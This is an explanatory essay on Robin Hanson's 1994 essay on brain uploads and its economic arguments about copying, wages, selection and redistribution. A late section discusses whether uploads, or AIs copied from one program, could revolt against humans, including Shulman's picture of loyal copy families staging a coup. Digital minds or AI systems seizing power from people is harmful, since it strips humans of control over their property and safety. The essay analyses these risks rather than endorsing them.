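# Robin Hanson's 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" and the origins of em economics

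## Where the essay came from

Robin Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First* is about what would happen to work, wages and wealth if people learned to run human brains as software before they could build human-level artificial intelligence (AI). Hanson was then a first-year graduate student in social science at the California Institute of Technology, and he published the essay in *Extropy*, a small Californian magazine about future technology. He concluded that workers who can copy themselves would multiply quickly, that wages would fall even as total wealth rose, and that selection among the copies would favour those who value life even when it is hard or short. He thought governments would do better to accept the change, or at worst tax it, than to delay it.

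The essay is subtitled "The Crack of a Future Dawn". Hanson thought the effects of most distant technologies were hard to forecast because so many other changes may come first. Uploading seemed to him an exception because it would be such a large change that some of its consequences would follow regardless of what the world was like beforehand.

### What an upload is

Hanson uses "upload" to mean a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. To make one, scientists must first learn to identify small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and to model how each unit's state changes as it interacts with its neighbours. Then they take apart a real brain, record every unit, its state and its connections, and build a model of the whole. Hanson argues that if the model of each unit is good enough, the full model will respond to inputs with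 the same sort of outputs as the original brain, though not every detail will match.

In Hanson's scenario, people could upload a brain without understanding how it thinks. He compares this to porting software. A programmer can move a program to a new machine without knowing how it works, as long as he knows the language it was written in. Building AI is more like writing a program from scratch. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing intelligence was among the hardest design tasks people face, though he granted that many AI researchers disagreed. If he was right, computers as powerful as a brain could arrive well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence into them, and uploading would be the quicker way to get that intelligence onto a computer.

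Hanson argued that a good enough model of the brain's parts should be possible, even if it is hard to find, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states survive small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that quantum gravity plays a part in the brain, which Hanson briefly dismissed as extremely unlikely. He was also brief about consciousness, writing that some people will doubt that an upload feels anything, but that it must act as if it does, so many people will believe that it does. His economic argument depends only on the upload's behaviour, since an employer pays for the work.

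Early models that got some detail wrong, such as the hormones that regulate emotion, would probably go mad, and so would a good model with no connection to the world. But Hanson thought that an upload with even crude eyes and fingers could write novels or do mathematics for pay. Once uploads could earn money, investors would have a reason to fund making them. The "dawn" in the essay's subtitle refers to the day this investment would begin.

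### The Extropians

The magazine belonged to the Extropians, a mostly American and largely libertarian movement of the late 1980s and 1990s. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death. Their founder, Max More, was a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles. The movement used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, defined it as the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for growth, among other qualities. According to Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, More and a co-editor produced 50 copies of the magazine's first issue in 1988. Members did much of their arguing on an email list that started in 1991.

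The Extropians were a small group. McClellan (1995), who profiled them in *The Tomorrow People* for the British newspaper *The Observer*, counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people checking the mailing list. The magazine may have reached more people, since Goertzel put its subscribers at several thousand before it moved to the web in 1997. McClellan named Hanson as chief among the magazine's thinkers and mentioned two of his subjects, uploading and a market in which people bet on disputed questions of science. In a later exchange with a critic (Hanson and Hughes, 2006), Hanson said he had long associated with people under the Extropian flag but rejected the label "extropian anarcho-capitalist".

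Uploading was familiar to these readers well before 1994. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described one way to upload a person, in which a robot surgeon opens an anaesthetised patient's skull and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. *Pattern Identity* summarises the passage as saying that the instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue and map its chemistry in three dimensions. In 1989 Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied what a large-scale analysis of the brain's structure would take. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied designs for computers with molecule-sized parts, and Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man* (1991) presented uploading in fiction. Hanson cites Merkle, Drexler and Platt in his essay. He does not cite Moravec, but thanks him for comments on a draft.

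*Extropy* itself had covered much of this material before Hanson's essay appeared in issue 13. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* shows a review of *Mind Children* in issue 2, a review of *The Silicon Man* in issue 8, an article on persons and programs by David Justin Ross in issue 9, Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" in issue 10 and Merkle's "Uploading Consciousness" in issue 11. Hanson took the technology as given and asked what the copies would earn, whereas the earlier articles, to judge by their titles, dealt mainly with whether uploading could work and whether the upload would still be the same person.

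### From a newsgroup post to an economic argument

Hanson had been asking a similar question for more than three years. On 31 December 1990, while working at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, he sent a message titled *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson, 1990) to sci.nanotech, an online discussion group about nanotechnology (the building of machines and materials atom by atom). In it he defended the claim, which he called outrageous, that with nanotechnology most people may live near the edge of poverty.

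The post divides the future into three ages. In the age of replication, molecular machines that can build almost anything, including copies of themselves, make wealth grow much faster than population, and nearly everyone lives well. In the age of uploading, the same machines take brains apart and rebuild the people in better hardware. In the age of AI, programs compete with human minds, or people learn enough about minds to alter and merge them. Hanson found this last age very hard to predict.

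In the middle age of Hanson's scenario, copying an uploaded mind is fairly cheap, so people who want to can multiply much faster than total wealth grows. Some surely will, and average wealth per copy may then drop until most copies are poor. Hanson called an agent "poor" if most of its capital was tied up in its own body. Such an agent must accept harsh and alien work and watch its money closely, because bankruptcy means erasure. Anyone who entered the age rich and refused to copy could still live in luxury.

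Hanson considered whether the kings could own the economy and leave the work to dumb machines. He guessed that the best return on capital would come from putting most of it into copies. In his example of an asteroid mine, one mind directing a billion simple digging machines would do worse than a thousand or a million minds with half as many machines. If he was right, the people who declined to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of the economy, however comfortable they were. He offered no model to support this claim about how useful minds are compared with machines. He closed by saying that the argument was less precise than he would like and asking readers where it went wrong.

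Hanson (1992) posted *Lillipution Uploads*, his next piece on the subject, on 5 May 1992. He observed that many people found uploading repellent, partly because the usual descriptions made uploads into abstract software living in arbitrary virtual worlds at millions of times human speed. He thought that much physical work would remain, that human brains are very good at it, and that a million slower minds would often be worth more than one extremely fast one. So he imagined uploads with tiny human-shaped bodies, each with just enough computing power in its head to keep up with its limbs.

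The size comes from scaling down a six-foot person with a brain cavity of 1,500 cubic centimetres. Memory fills half of the small cavity and processors fill the other half, based on Drexler's estimates for mechanical computers at molecular scale. His memory design takes up 40 cubic nanometres per bit. If a brain model needs 10^15 bits, the memory occupies 4 × 10^16 cubic nanometres, and the cavity must be twice as large, 8 × 10^16. A full-sized cavity has about 19 million times that volume. The cube root of 19 million is about 266, so the body is 1/266 of the person's height, or roughly 7 millimetres.

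Speed comes with the size. Hanson assumed that in a body of similar materials the time a movement takes shrinks in proportion to height, so a leg 266 times shorter finishes its stride in 1/266 of the time. With *c* standing for the memory a brain model needs, in units of 10^15 bits, his results are:

height = 6.8 mm × *c*^(1/3)

speed of body movements = 266 × *c*^(−1/3) times human speed

The body's height varies with the cube root of the brain's memory, so a thousandfold disagreement about the memory changes the height only tenfold. Moravec's estimate of the memory was a tenth of Hanson's round number, which gives a body about 3 millimetres tall and 570 times as fast as ours. An estimate by Schwartz in the journal *Daedalus* was a hundred times Hanson's number, which gives a body about 32 millimetres tall and 57 times as fast.

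If simulating a brain at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions a second, the processors in the other half of the cavity could run the mind 640 times faster than ours, more than twice the speed the body needs, but they would give off 56 watts. Hanson remarked that such people would glow like Tinkerbell. In his formula, heat falls with the square of the speed, so running the processors more slowly helps a good deal. But heat also rises in direct proportion to the memory, since a bigger cavity holds more processors. On Schwartz's figures, a body the length of a thumb joint would have to shed about 5,600 watts, and its processors could hardly slow down without the mind falling behind the limbs. The tiny bodies therefore work only if simulating a brain takes few computing resources.

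The 1994 essay keeps this description but lowers the figures to about 7 millimetres, 260 times human speed and 16 watts. It also repeats the 1992 remark that billions of these people could live in one large building. That remark is the useful part for the economics, because it means a shortage of room would not stop the population from growing.

Hanson worked out the economics in the winter of 1993, after leaving NASA that year to begin his doctorate. In Future Thinkers' *Robin Hanson*, a podcast interview about his later book *The Age of Em*, he recalled going home for his first Christmas vacation and applying the basic economic concepts he had been learning to this unusual scenario. He published the result the next year in what he called "an obscure journal", then mostly left the subject alone for two decades. He didn't mention the 1990 post when the interviewer asked how the idea came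 about, but the post is consistent with his account. The idea that cheap copying could make most copies poor dates from 1990, and he added the analysis during the vacation three years later.

"If Uploads Come First" adds a labour market to the 1990 post, which covered wealth per copy but not wages. In the essay, an upload who works as a contract lawyer weighs what a copy of her could earn, and wages in her trade fall towards the lowest that any capable upload will accept. The essay also adds investors, who can lend the money for a new brain and body and be repaid from the copy's wages, so copying no longer depends on the savings of the person copied.

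In the 1990 post, Hanson saw that people who refuse to copy themselves would lose ground, but he treated what people want as fixed. By 1994 he expected the wants themselves to change, because lenders would favour the uploads most willing to work for little, and those uploads would multiply fastest. He also recommended a policy in the essay, which he had not done in the post. He argued that uploads should be allowed to live and trade among ordinary people, and that copying should be taxed if voters insist, but not banned. The post relied on molecular machines to dismantle the brain, whereas the essay leaves the method open, so its economic argument does not depend on nanotechnology.

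In the essay, dated 8 March 1994, Hanson thanks more than twenty people, among them More, Merkle and the novelist Vernor Vinge, and says that many of the discussions behind it took place on the Extropians' mailing list. He also thanks Jay Prime Positive, who appears at the start of McClellan's article, looking forward to having several bodies and several copies of himself.

### How the essay circulated

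The magazine was too small to bring the essay many readers, and it spread mostly through the web. Joe Strout, who ran the Mind Uploading Home Page, a site about the science of uploading, converted the text to HTML on 21 June 1995. The same year, *Extropy* printed a two-page version of Hanson's 1992 post on tiny bodies, according to his list *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*.

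Members of the mailing list began sending the essay to people who were new to the question. In September 1996 a member, Dan Clemmensen, wrote that he could not see how uploads would multiply any faster than biological people. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Poor Masses*, replied in one sentence that uploads are easily copied because they are digital, and gave a link. A year later another member posted *The Upload Economy* (YakWaxx, 1997), which imagined a society where each person's product is himself and others copy whatever they like about him. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: The Upload Economy*, referred the writer to Hanson's essay, which he said had reached much the same conclusion.

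Sandberg also saw a difference between the newcomer's idea and Hanson's. The newcomer wanted to copy a sense of humour or a grasp of quantum theory from one mind and paste it into another. That can't be done with Hanson's uploads, because the people who made them ported the brain without understanding it and would not know which part to cut. Sandberg expected this limit to last until people learned to reverse-engineer minds. The newcomer answered, "And here's me thinking I'm original," in a reply that Sandberg quoted two days later.

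The essay also reached readers outside the movement. KurzweilAI.net, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, reprinted *If Uploads Come First* on 5 June 2001. Doyle (2003), in *Wetwares* (University of Minnesota Press), quoted its closing advice to spread investments before uploads arrive. The bioethicist James Hughes, who disliked the essay's politics, attacked it in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* and described it as "now often-cited".

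## How copying lowers wages

Hanson's argument about wages starts with people who have not uploaded, because copies can only take jobs that people still hold. He assumed that AI would prove hard and that human intelligence would therefore stay very productive, meaning that an economy using substantially less human labour would produce substantially less. Machines might outperform people at many particular tasks, and a person with artificial aids might produce many times what a person does today. But he thought the aids would achieve far less without a human mind to direct them.

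### Why people would still work

A footnote in the essay sketches a standard economic model in which output is roughly a product of powers of labour and other capital. In its simplest form:

output = labour^*α* × capital^(1−*α*)

If *α* is 0.7 (an invented figure), halving the labour cuts output by 38 per cent, however much capital the economy has. In a competitive market, workers receive 70 per cent of output whether the society is poor or rich. This is why Hanson could expect most wealth to remain in people's ability to work, even if the median worker became incredibly wealthy by 1994 standards. Uploads count as labour in this formula, but a factory can produce them.

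The footnote also deals with how much people choose to work. It makes a person's utility roughly a product of powers of leisure and consumption. Let *a* be the weight she puts on leisure, *w* the wage for working all the time, and *v* her income from other sources. She chooses the share of her time to spend at leisure, *l*, that maximises

*l*^*a* × (*v* + *w*(1 − *l*))^(1−*a*)

and the answer, up to a maximum of 1, is

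*l* = *a*(1 + *v*/*w*)

She acts as if she had a budget of *v* + *w*, the most she could earn, and spent the fraction *a* of it buying back her own time at the price *w*. If she has no other income, her leisure is *a*, so a tenfold rise in wages leaves her hours unchanged. Hanson thought this explained why leisure had changed little over the last few centuries while wealth rose dramatically, though he gave no figures.

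If she owns a hundred workers as skilled as herself, then ignoring their upkeep, *v* is 100*w* and the formula gives 101*a*, so she stops working unless she puts almost no weight on leisure. Hanson compared having loyal human-level AIs to owning these workers. People without such AIs still have to earn a living, and a fall in wages hurts them.

### The lawyer and her copy

The contract lawyer in Hanson's example is initially neutral about whether more people like her exist. If someone offered to pay for a copy of her, she would keep her unique possessions, her spouse and her job, and the copy would start from scratch. She might agree if she thought the copy would find life worth living. That depends on whether the copy's wages, plus interest on any wealth it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

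If wages are high enough, the copy can even start in debt to the lender who paid for its hardware. Hanson then adds the lawyer's own feelings, since she may enjoy the company of copies but dislike the competition. All of this comes down to a minimum acceptable income, and she goes on copying while

wage > minimum acceptable income + yearly payments on the hardware

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the hardware for each copy costs $20,000 and the interest rate is 10 per cent, so the interest is $2,000 a year. A lawyer who wants $30,000 a year for each copy stops copying when the wage falls to $32,000. Another equally good lawyer accepts $8,000 and continues until the wage falls to $10,000. The first lawyer must then accept that wage or leave the profession.

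A few willing uploads can therefore set the wage for everyone in the trade, as long as, Hanson says, there are enough of them that they can't conspire to keep wages high. Each may see that her copies are driving down the price of her work, but if she holds back, a rival will make the copies instead. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen, and a large fraction of those now working are copies of one person. The wage here means pay per unit of work, so a fast upload may draft many contracts in a day and still receive very little for each.

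The $2,000 in the example assumes that hardware keeps its value, which computers do not. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a later formal model, calculated what a computer must earn each year to be worth buying:

yearly earnings = price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price is falling)

If machine prices halve every two years, they fall at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year. The $20,000 machine must then earn about $8,900 in its first year, and the willing lawyer stops copying when the wage falls to about $17,000 instead of $10,000. Falling prices give investors a reason to wait, but they also keep lowering the wage at which a copy pays for itself.

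### What slows the fall

Hanson expected wages to fall sooner in some jobs than in others. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so he thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. A large family of copies would also think alike, which is a handicap in creative trades. He thought this sameness might help in contract law, because many standardised workers can build a reputation together.

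Employers also take time to absorb new workers. A fast upload might read the relevant books quickly, but people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and at first most of those colleagues would be ordinary humans. The machinery would also run at human speed, so employers would gain little by paying for a much faster mind. As uploads became a larger part of the economy, communities of them could standardise on higher speeds.

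Some trades would have no trained upload. Copies would still enter them, but more slowly, if the wage covered the cost of learning the trade as well as the minimum acceptable income. Hanson compared this to software, which is expensive to write and cheap to copy. A family that has paid for long training may charge well above the cost of one more copy to recover the expense, and it may control the number of copies centrally to keep the price up. This exception to the lawyer example lasts only while no rival finds it worthwhile to train.

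Hanson later combined these factors in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, by then calling uploads "ems". The wage for a type of job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra is needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Training that costs $1 million adds $1,000 to each wage when spread over a thousand copies and $1 when spread over a million, so it protects wages mainly in trades with few trained copies.

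### How selection lowers the minimum

So far the argument takes people's wants as given. If no capable lawyer would accept less than $8,000, the wage would stop falling at $10,000. Hanson called such a stopping point a values limit, reached when almost no capable, versatile upload thinks more copies are worth making at the going wage. He agreed that the limit would hold if values stayed the same, since few people who would make productive uploads would be willing to work for bare subsistence, but he did not expect values to stay the same.

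Hanson's reasons come from evolution. Values that lead people to leave more descendants should spread if the descendants inherit them. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that had averaged nine children per family for a century, as the sort of minority that could eventually dominate a population. Among ordinary humans this takes many generations, and the world changes before it can have much effect. But a copy needs no childhood or schooling, and it inherits the original's values almost exactly. If someone paid for the manufacturing, the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories built brains and bodies.

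Lenders would speed this up. At a wage of $10,000, a copy who needs $8,000 to live has $2,000 left for the lender. A copy who needs only $5,000 has $5,000 left, and is much more likely to repay if business turns bad. As investors chose copies who need less, the minimum would fall. If one copy of the willing lawyer comes to accept $6,000, copies of that copy can lower the wage to $8,000.

Selection also needs variation, and copies start out identical. Hanson thought that once the most extreme of the original uploads had filled the occupations, values could change only as fast as people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He still expected plenty of variation. He claimed, without naming a study, that identical twins who live together differ more than those reared apart, and so he expected an upload with a million copies to try even harder to be different. He also foresaw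 that someone might use drugs or torture to change an upload's values, restarting from the same saved state after each attempt. He did not advocate this and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

Wages would stop falling at the subsistence limit, where cutting an upload's standard of living further would damage her work so much that she could not earn enough to pay for even the lower standard. In the invented example, if power, space, repairs and necessary rest cost $1,000 a year, the limit is a wage of $3,000.

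Even if people find such a life unattractive, their descendants may lead it. In 1997 Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians' mailing list, worried that competition would push uploads to run their brains at unpleasantly high speeds. Hanson compared the change to the move from nomadic herding to farming. By most accounts farmers ate worse and worked harder, but farming could support far more people, and most of us descend from farmers.

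### Why uploads would not be "as poor as possible"

Readers often summarise the essay as predicting that uploads will work for subsistence wages. The exchange in Hanson and Hughes (2006) quotes a typical version from Hughes's book, in which the uploads earn only the cost of their electricity and disk space while a few successful ones rule over them. Hanson denied having written about a ruling elite but did not dispute the description of wages. He had encouraged that description in a 1999 message, in which he saw very little chance that cheap copying would leave the typical copy with an income much above "subsistence".

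Hanson predicted that selection would favour whatever gives a line of copies the best long-term financial return, counting investments in new copies, new skills and even leisure. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground. Those who copy wildly because they like the idea of having many copies would become numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population. Hanson concluded that uploads would not become "as poor as possible". They would give up frills that do nothing for long-term productivity, but keep savings and holidays that improve the next year's work.

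He based this on a model by the economists Hansson and Stuart. Their 1990 paper, *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, studied what happens when natural selection acts on preferences and population size adjusts. In equilibrium, the population is the largest the environment can sustain, which fits the prediction of crowding and low wages. But people also save a great deal. They value future generations' welfare as much as their own and save at what economists call the golden rule rate, which gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations.

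Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that savings rates in developed Western countries are well below the golden rule rate. The model therefore describes present-day savers poorly, and Hanson's argument requires copying to bring uploads to the model's equilibrium much faster than childbearing has moved humans toward it.

Copying gives another reason to expect uploads to be patient. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculated that evolved human preferences should produce a long-term interest rate of about 2 per cent a year, enough to halve the value of a benefit that arrives one generation later. Because a copy carries everything from the original, while a child carries only half of a parent's genes, this reason for impatience disappears for uploads. Hanson (1997) made the same comparison in *Evolved Preferences*, though he credited Rogers's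 result to Hansson and Stuart. He expected the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction to prevail.

Selection should also change how uploads feel about being ended. Suppose a business venture needs a new copy and $20,000, and one venture in ten returns $500,000. In the other nine, the copy runs out of money and the hardware's owners evict it. A thousand such ventures cost $20 million and return about $50 million, so a family willing to make them grows rich while about 900 of its members end. Many people would refuse because they regard eviction as death. Others might compare it to forgetting a party where they got too drunk, since they lose only what happened after the last copy was made. Hanson expected the second attitude to spread. In the later io9 interview, he described an em who works eight hours and then ends. Its hardware costs a third as much per working hour as that of an em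 who rests for the other sixteen.

This does not make reckless families successful, because some gambles affect every copy at once. If a yearly bet either triples the stake or loses it, with equal chances, a family that always stakes everything gains 50 per cent a year on average but has only one chance in 1,024 of owning anything after ten years. If it stakes a quarter of its wealth each time, its wealth typically grows by about 6 per cent a year. Hanson makes this point in a technical footnote, where he says that an upload should be nearly neutral about risk over the long term, which implies more caution about each short period.

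### Whether demand would hold wages up

Members of the mailing list discussed much of this in December 1999, after one asked whether uploads would run out of room to store their memories. Sandberg thought the solar system had space for huge populations and that resources would be a problem only on timescales longer than millennia. He also doubted that anyone would need so many copies, arguing that colonising space would be mostly routine work that relatively few uploads could manage. Lawyers and consultants might be wanted in large numbers, but he thought uploads would more likely spread into many new kinds of activity and compete less directly.

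In his reply to Sandberg, Hanson said the question was whether the population would grow faster than the economy. For the past few hundred years the economy had grown faster, doubling about every 15 years, which is faster than people can raise and train children. For many millennia before that it had doubled about every 900 years, so population easily kept up and incomes stayed near subsistence. Uploads could copy themselves faster than the economy could double, even if it doubled every year, so he predicted a return to the older pattern. He took Sandberg to be forecasting less demand for intelligent labour and called that "pretty unlikely".

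The next day Hanson gave a more general answer to another member, Billy Brown. Brown had suggested that one upload might do thousands of jobs, that simple software would take over the easy ones, and that a mostly service economy might grow as fast as uploads could multiply. Hanson replied that he was assuming a very low and flat supply curve for labour. More computers could be made quickly and cheaply, without the cost of each one rising. Demand then has no effect on the wage. If buyers want 10,000 of the lawyers in the invented example at $10,000 each, and demand doubles, there will soon be 20,000 lawyers and the wage will still be $10,000.

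This is a good answer to the claim that the world needs only a modest number of uploads, because a modest number would earn no more. It is a less complete answer to Sandberg's picture of uploads spreading into new activities. In a new activity, few people may have the right skills at first, and they can charge more until rivals finish training. If new activities keep appearing faster than rivals can train, some uploads will always be able to charge more.

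The flat supply curve is also an assumption about the physical world. Hanson's formal model takes the price of computers as given at each date, however many people buy, so it cannot test whether mass copying would make them more expensive. Factories need materials, and brains need space, power and cooling. The essay's crowded high-rise depends on having enough power and cooling. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) expected land near the centres of upload cities to cost more. The Sun also sets a limit, which Bradbury, another member of the list, put at about 10^26 running minds. A population of ten billion would reach that limit after about 53 doublings, which at one doubling a year would take about half a century rather than Sandberg's millennia.

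Once such inputs become scarce, the supply curve slopes upwards and demand affects the wage. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. He finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing resources needed for the same work, which is what those resources could earn in another use. If computing is scarce, this opportunity cost may be well above the cost of building the computers.

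This higher wage would do little for the uploads. If crowding adds $5,000 a year to the lawyer's power bill, the copying stops when the wage falls to $15,000 instead of $10,000, and each copy still has $8,000 to live on. The extra money goes to whoever owns the power supply. For ordinary workers, scarcity may even make things worse. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that wages could fall that low because many more workers would be sharing essential inputs that cannot be expanded quickly.

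## Who gains, who loses and what governments could do

Cheap copies would lower the wages ordinary people can earn, but raise the return on the things people work with, such as land, buildings and machines. Hanson expected the gain to exceed the loss, increasing total wealth, so he thought it possible to make almost everyone better off, including those who never upload. He didn't say it was certain, because the gain goes to owners and many people own very little.

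### What an ordinary human would earn

An invented example, which ignores the cost of the uploads' hardware, gives a sense of the sizes involved. It uses the same kind of formula as the essay's footnote on work:

output = *K*^(1/3) × *N*^(2/3)

where *K* is capital and *N* is the number of workers, with one unit of capital per worker at the start. Workers receive two thirds of output and owners of capital the rest, so a person with an average share of capital has an income of 1, made up of 0.67 in wages and 0.33 from capital.

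If copying multiplies the number of workers tenfold while capital stays fixed and the original humans still own all of it, output rises to 4.64 times its old level. The wage falls to 46 per cent of what it was, because ten times as many workers share the two thirds of output that goes to labour.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Income from an average share of capital | 0.33 | 1.55 |
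| Total for a human with an average share | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Total for a human with no capital | 0.67 | 0.31 |

The average human could stop working and still be richer than before, as Hanson said. Someone who owns nothing starts with a smaller income and loses more than half of it. To break even, a person needs about 29 per cent of the average share. If the workers multiply a hundredfold instead, 8 per cent is enough, but the wage falls to 0.14. Hanson therefore urged readers to buy mutual funds and real estate before uploads arrive, to look for ways to sell part of their future wages in exchange for other assets, and to save more if they could do neither. He recommended the same strategy in case AI came first.

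Hanson's own account relies on loans as well as land and machines. Most humans must own a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and much of the uploads' wages must go to repaying those loans. The law must therefore let lenders protect themselves, for instance by refusing anyone whose copy has deliberately defaulted or by lending to a whole copy family at once. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a later book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, adds that humans must keep others from taking their property and must not multiply too much.

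Hanson foresaw that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. In the example, if one human in ten owns all the capital, the owner's income rises from 4 to 15.8, while the other nine lose 0.36 each. A tax of about 21 per cent on the owner's income from capital would restore the nine to their old incomes and still leave the owner with more than three times the original income.

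### Taxes and delay

Hanson expected a strong political reaction against "machine-people" who compete for wages. He thought a ban would mostly fail. Without a world government or a firm agreement among many countries, some country would develop uploading anyway, and even a world government might miss secret copying. He thought politicians who had to act should instead tax uploads and copies and give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. The tax would slow the growth of wealth, but wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads.

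Hanson admitted that governments often fail to identify the losers from a change. He also noted that this tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately. In the income example, an upload and a human without capital earn the same 0.31, though the human probably costs far more to keep alive. A tax on capital would fall on the people who gain most, but he did not discuss one.

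Hanson's case against delay assumes that computers would keep improving while politicians held uploading back, so copies would be cheap and fast as soon as uploading arrived. The earliest uploads could quickly gain experience and a reputation, and billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job before equally able people had a chance. The change would also be more sudden, with more risk of war and unrest. He therefore preferred to speed up the research.

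*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) can be used to check this. It generates 100,000 random scenarios in which uploading needs enough computing power, a method of scanning brains and enough neuroscience to interpret the scans. If computing power arrives last, as it did in 56 per cent of the scenarios, a million dollars can run at most one upload at first, and society has plenty of warning. If scanning or neuroscience arrives last, the same money may run hundreds of uploads at once, and in extreme cases billions. Sandberg based the inputs largely on his own guesses, so the percentages mean little, but the model supports Hanson's reasoning that holding back brain research while computers improve makes the change more sudden, which slowing the computers would not do.

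Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, likewise conclude that earlier uploading appears safer because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. But a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that faster research has its own danger because researchers cannot reach a whole upload without first making partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities.

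Starting early might not spread the opportunities widely either. In a July 2000 message, *Corporate Uploads Take Over*, Hanson supposed that uploads would become profitable well before most individuals could afford to upload themselves without destroying their brains. Companies would then make most of the first uploads and have the advantage in filling jobs.

### Whether uploads would revolt

Even well-diversified humans would lose if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized everything else. Hanson compared this to short people rising up one night to kill all the tall people. He argued that short people refrain because some of their best friends are tall and because blond people might be the next victims. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. He therefore advised letting uploads live and work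 among ordinary people and use the same financial institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily. In a footnote, he extended the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

Hanson's warning about heavy taxes limits his tax proposal, since a tax large enough to compensate every displaced worker might give uploads a common grievance. His evidence that mixing reduces violence consists of a few general examples without data, and groups may mix because they are already at peace. Mixing also doesn't always prevent violence. Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda shared a language, lived in the same villages and often married each other before the genocide, which began a month after the date on Hanson's essay.

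Integration would also be harder with uploads than with short people. An upload running 260 times faster than a human would experience more than four hours while its human friend talked for a minute. Copies in one family also share memories and loyalties, while short people have little in common besides their height.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how such a family might act as a single unit. Its members test a saved mind thoroughly, make many copies of it, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties can change. The copies accept deletion because they care more about the family's aims than their own survival. They could cooperate without laws or contracts, and could even choose a war that killed 90 per cent of them, since the survivors could soon replace the dead.

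In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that strong loyalty is common in small teams but much weaker in nations, and that people who want the same things can still coordinate badly. Copies repeatedly restarted from one saved mind would also lose the skills that different jobs require. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains from cooperation at lower cost. This is a good reply about running an economy, which takes many skills over many years, but a coup may need only many reliable copies for a few days. The comparison with short people therefore remains too reassuring. AIs copied from a single program would raise the same problem.

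Security matters at least as much as goodwill. Eckersley and Sandberg judge uploading comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, and destabilising if computing time is easy to steal. Uploads themselves could also be stolen. Hanson warned that if pirates stole one copy of a person, millions of copies might be tortured into working as slaves. He expected some uploads to prefer physical bodies, with skulls rigged to self-destruct if anyone broke in.

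### Finney's objection

Hanson did not think the falling wealth of each copy was bad for the uploads. He wrote that uploads who chose to copy themselves would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure.

In July 2000 Hal Finney questioned this on the Extropians' mailing list, in a discussion titled *Upload Economics*. He wrote that each upload might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, but might still agree to make one or two more copies of itself, perhaps because someone else paid for them. Every new copy slightly lowers the wage for all the others, and whoever makes it doesn't bear that cost. The uploads could therefore all act rationally and end up in a situation none of them wanted.

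Hanson answered the same evening that the lower wage was a pecuniary externality, an effect on other people that works only through prices. When a new bakery opens, other bakers lose sales, but in a competitive market customers gain more than the bakers lose. A new copy likewise hurts rival workers and helps employers. He concluded that there was no net loss, and that with some redistribution, allowing uploads would make every creature, upload or not, better off. In his view, people who argue against having more children usually have to assume that the goal is to maximize average wealth, however few people that leaves.

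In the income example, each original worker loses 0.36 in wages while the average owner gains 1.21 from capital, which answers the suggestion that copying wastes wealth. But it does not support Hanson's claim about what uploads prefer. An upload who makes one more copy shows only that the copy is worth making at the current wage, not that she prefers the wage that results when everyone does the same.

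Finney's two populations also have the same total income, a billion dollars. The second has more uploads but no more money, so any compensation would have to come from the people who pay less for their work. Two days later Hanson conceded to another member, Robert Bradbury, that such transfers typically do not happen, though governments and courts sometimes arrange them. He added that people could protect themselves by holding diversified assets, which would do little for a copy who starts life in debt.

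Finney had also asked what would happen if the political system gave uploads equal weight when it redistributed wealth. If the people in the income example shared all output equally, each would receive 0.46, less than half of what the average human had before. The humans' large gains depend on their keeping the capital to themselves. Everyone can still be better off in Hanson's sense, but only if a poor upload benefits from existing.

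### The debate with James Hughes

James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in *Citizen Cyborg*, and said it repeated Marx's prediction of universal misery, but set inside the Matrix. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and replied on the World Transhumanist Association's email list. In the debate that followed, they first disagreed about what kind of essay "If Uploads Come First" was.

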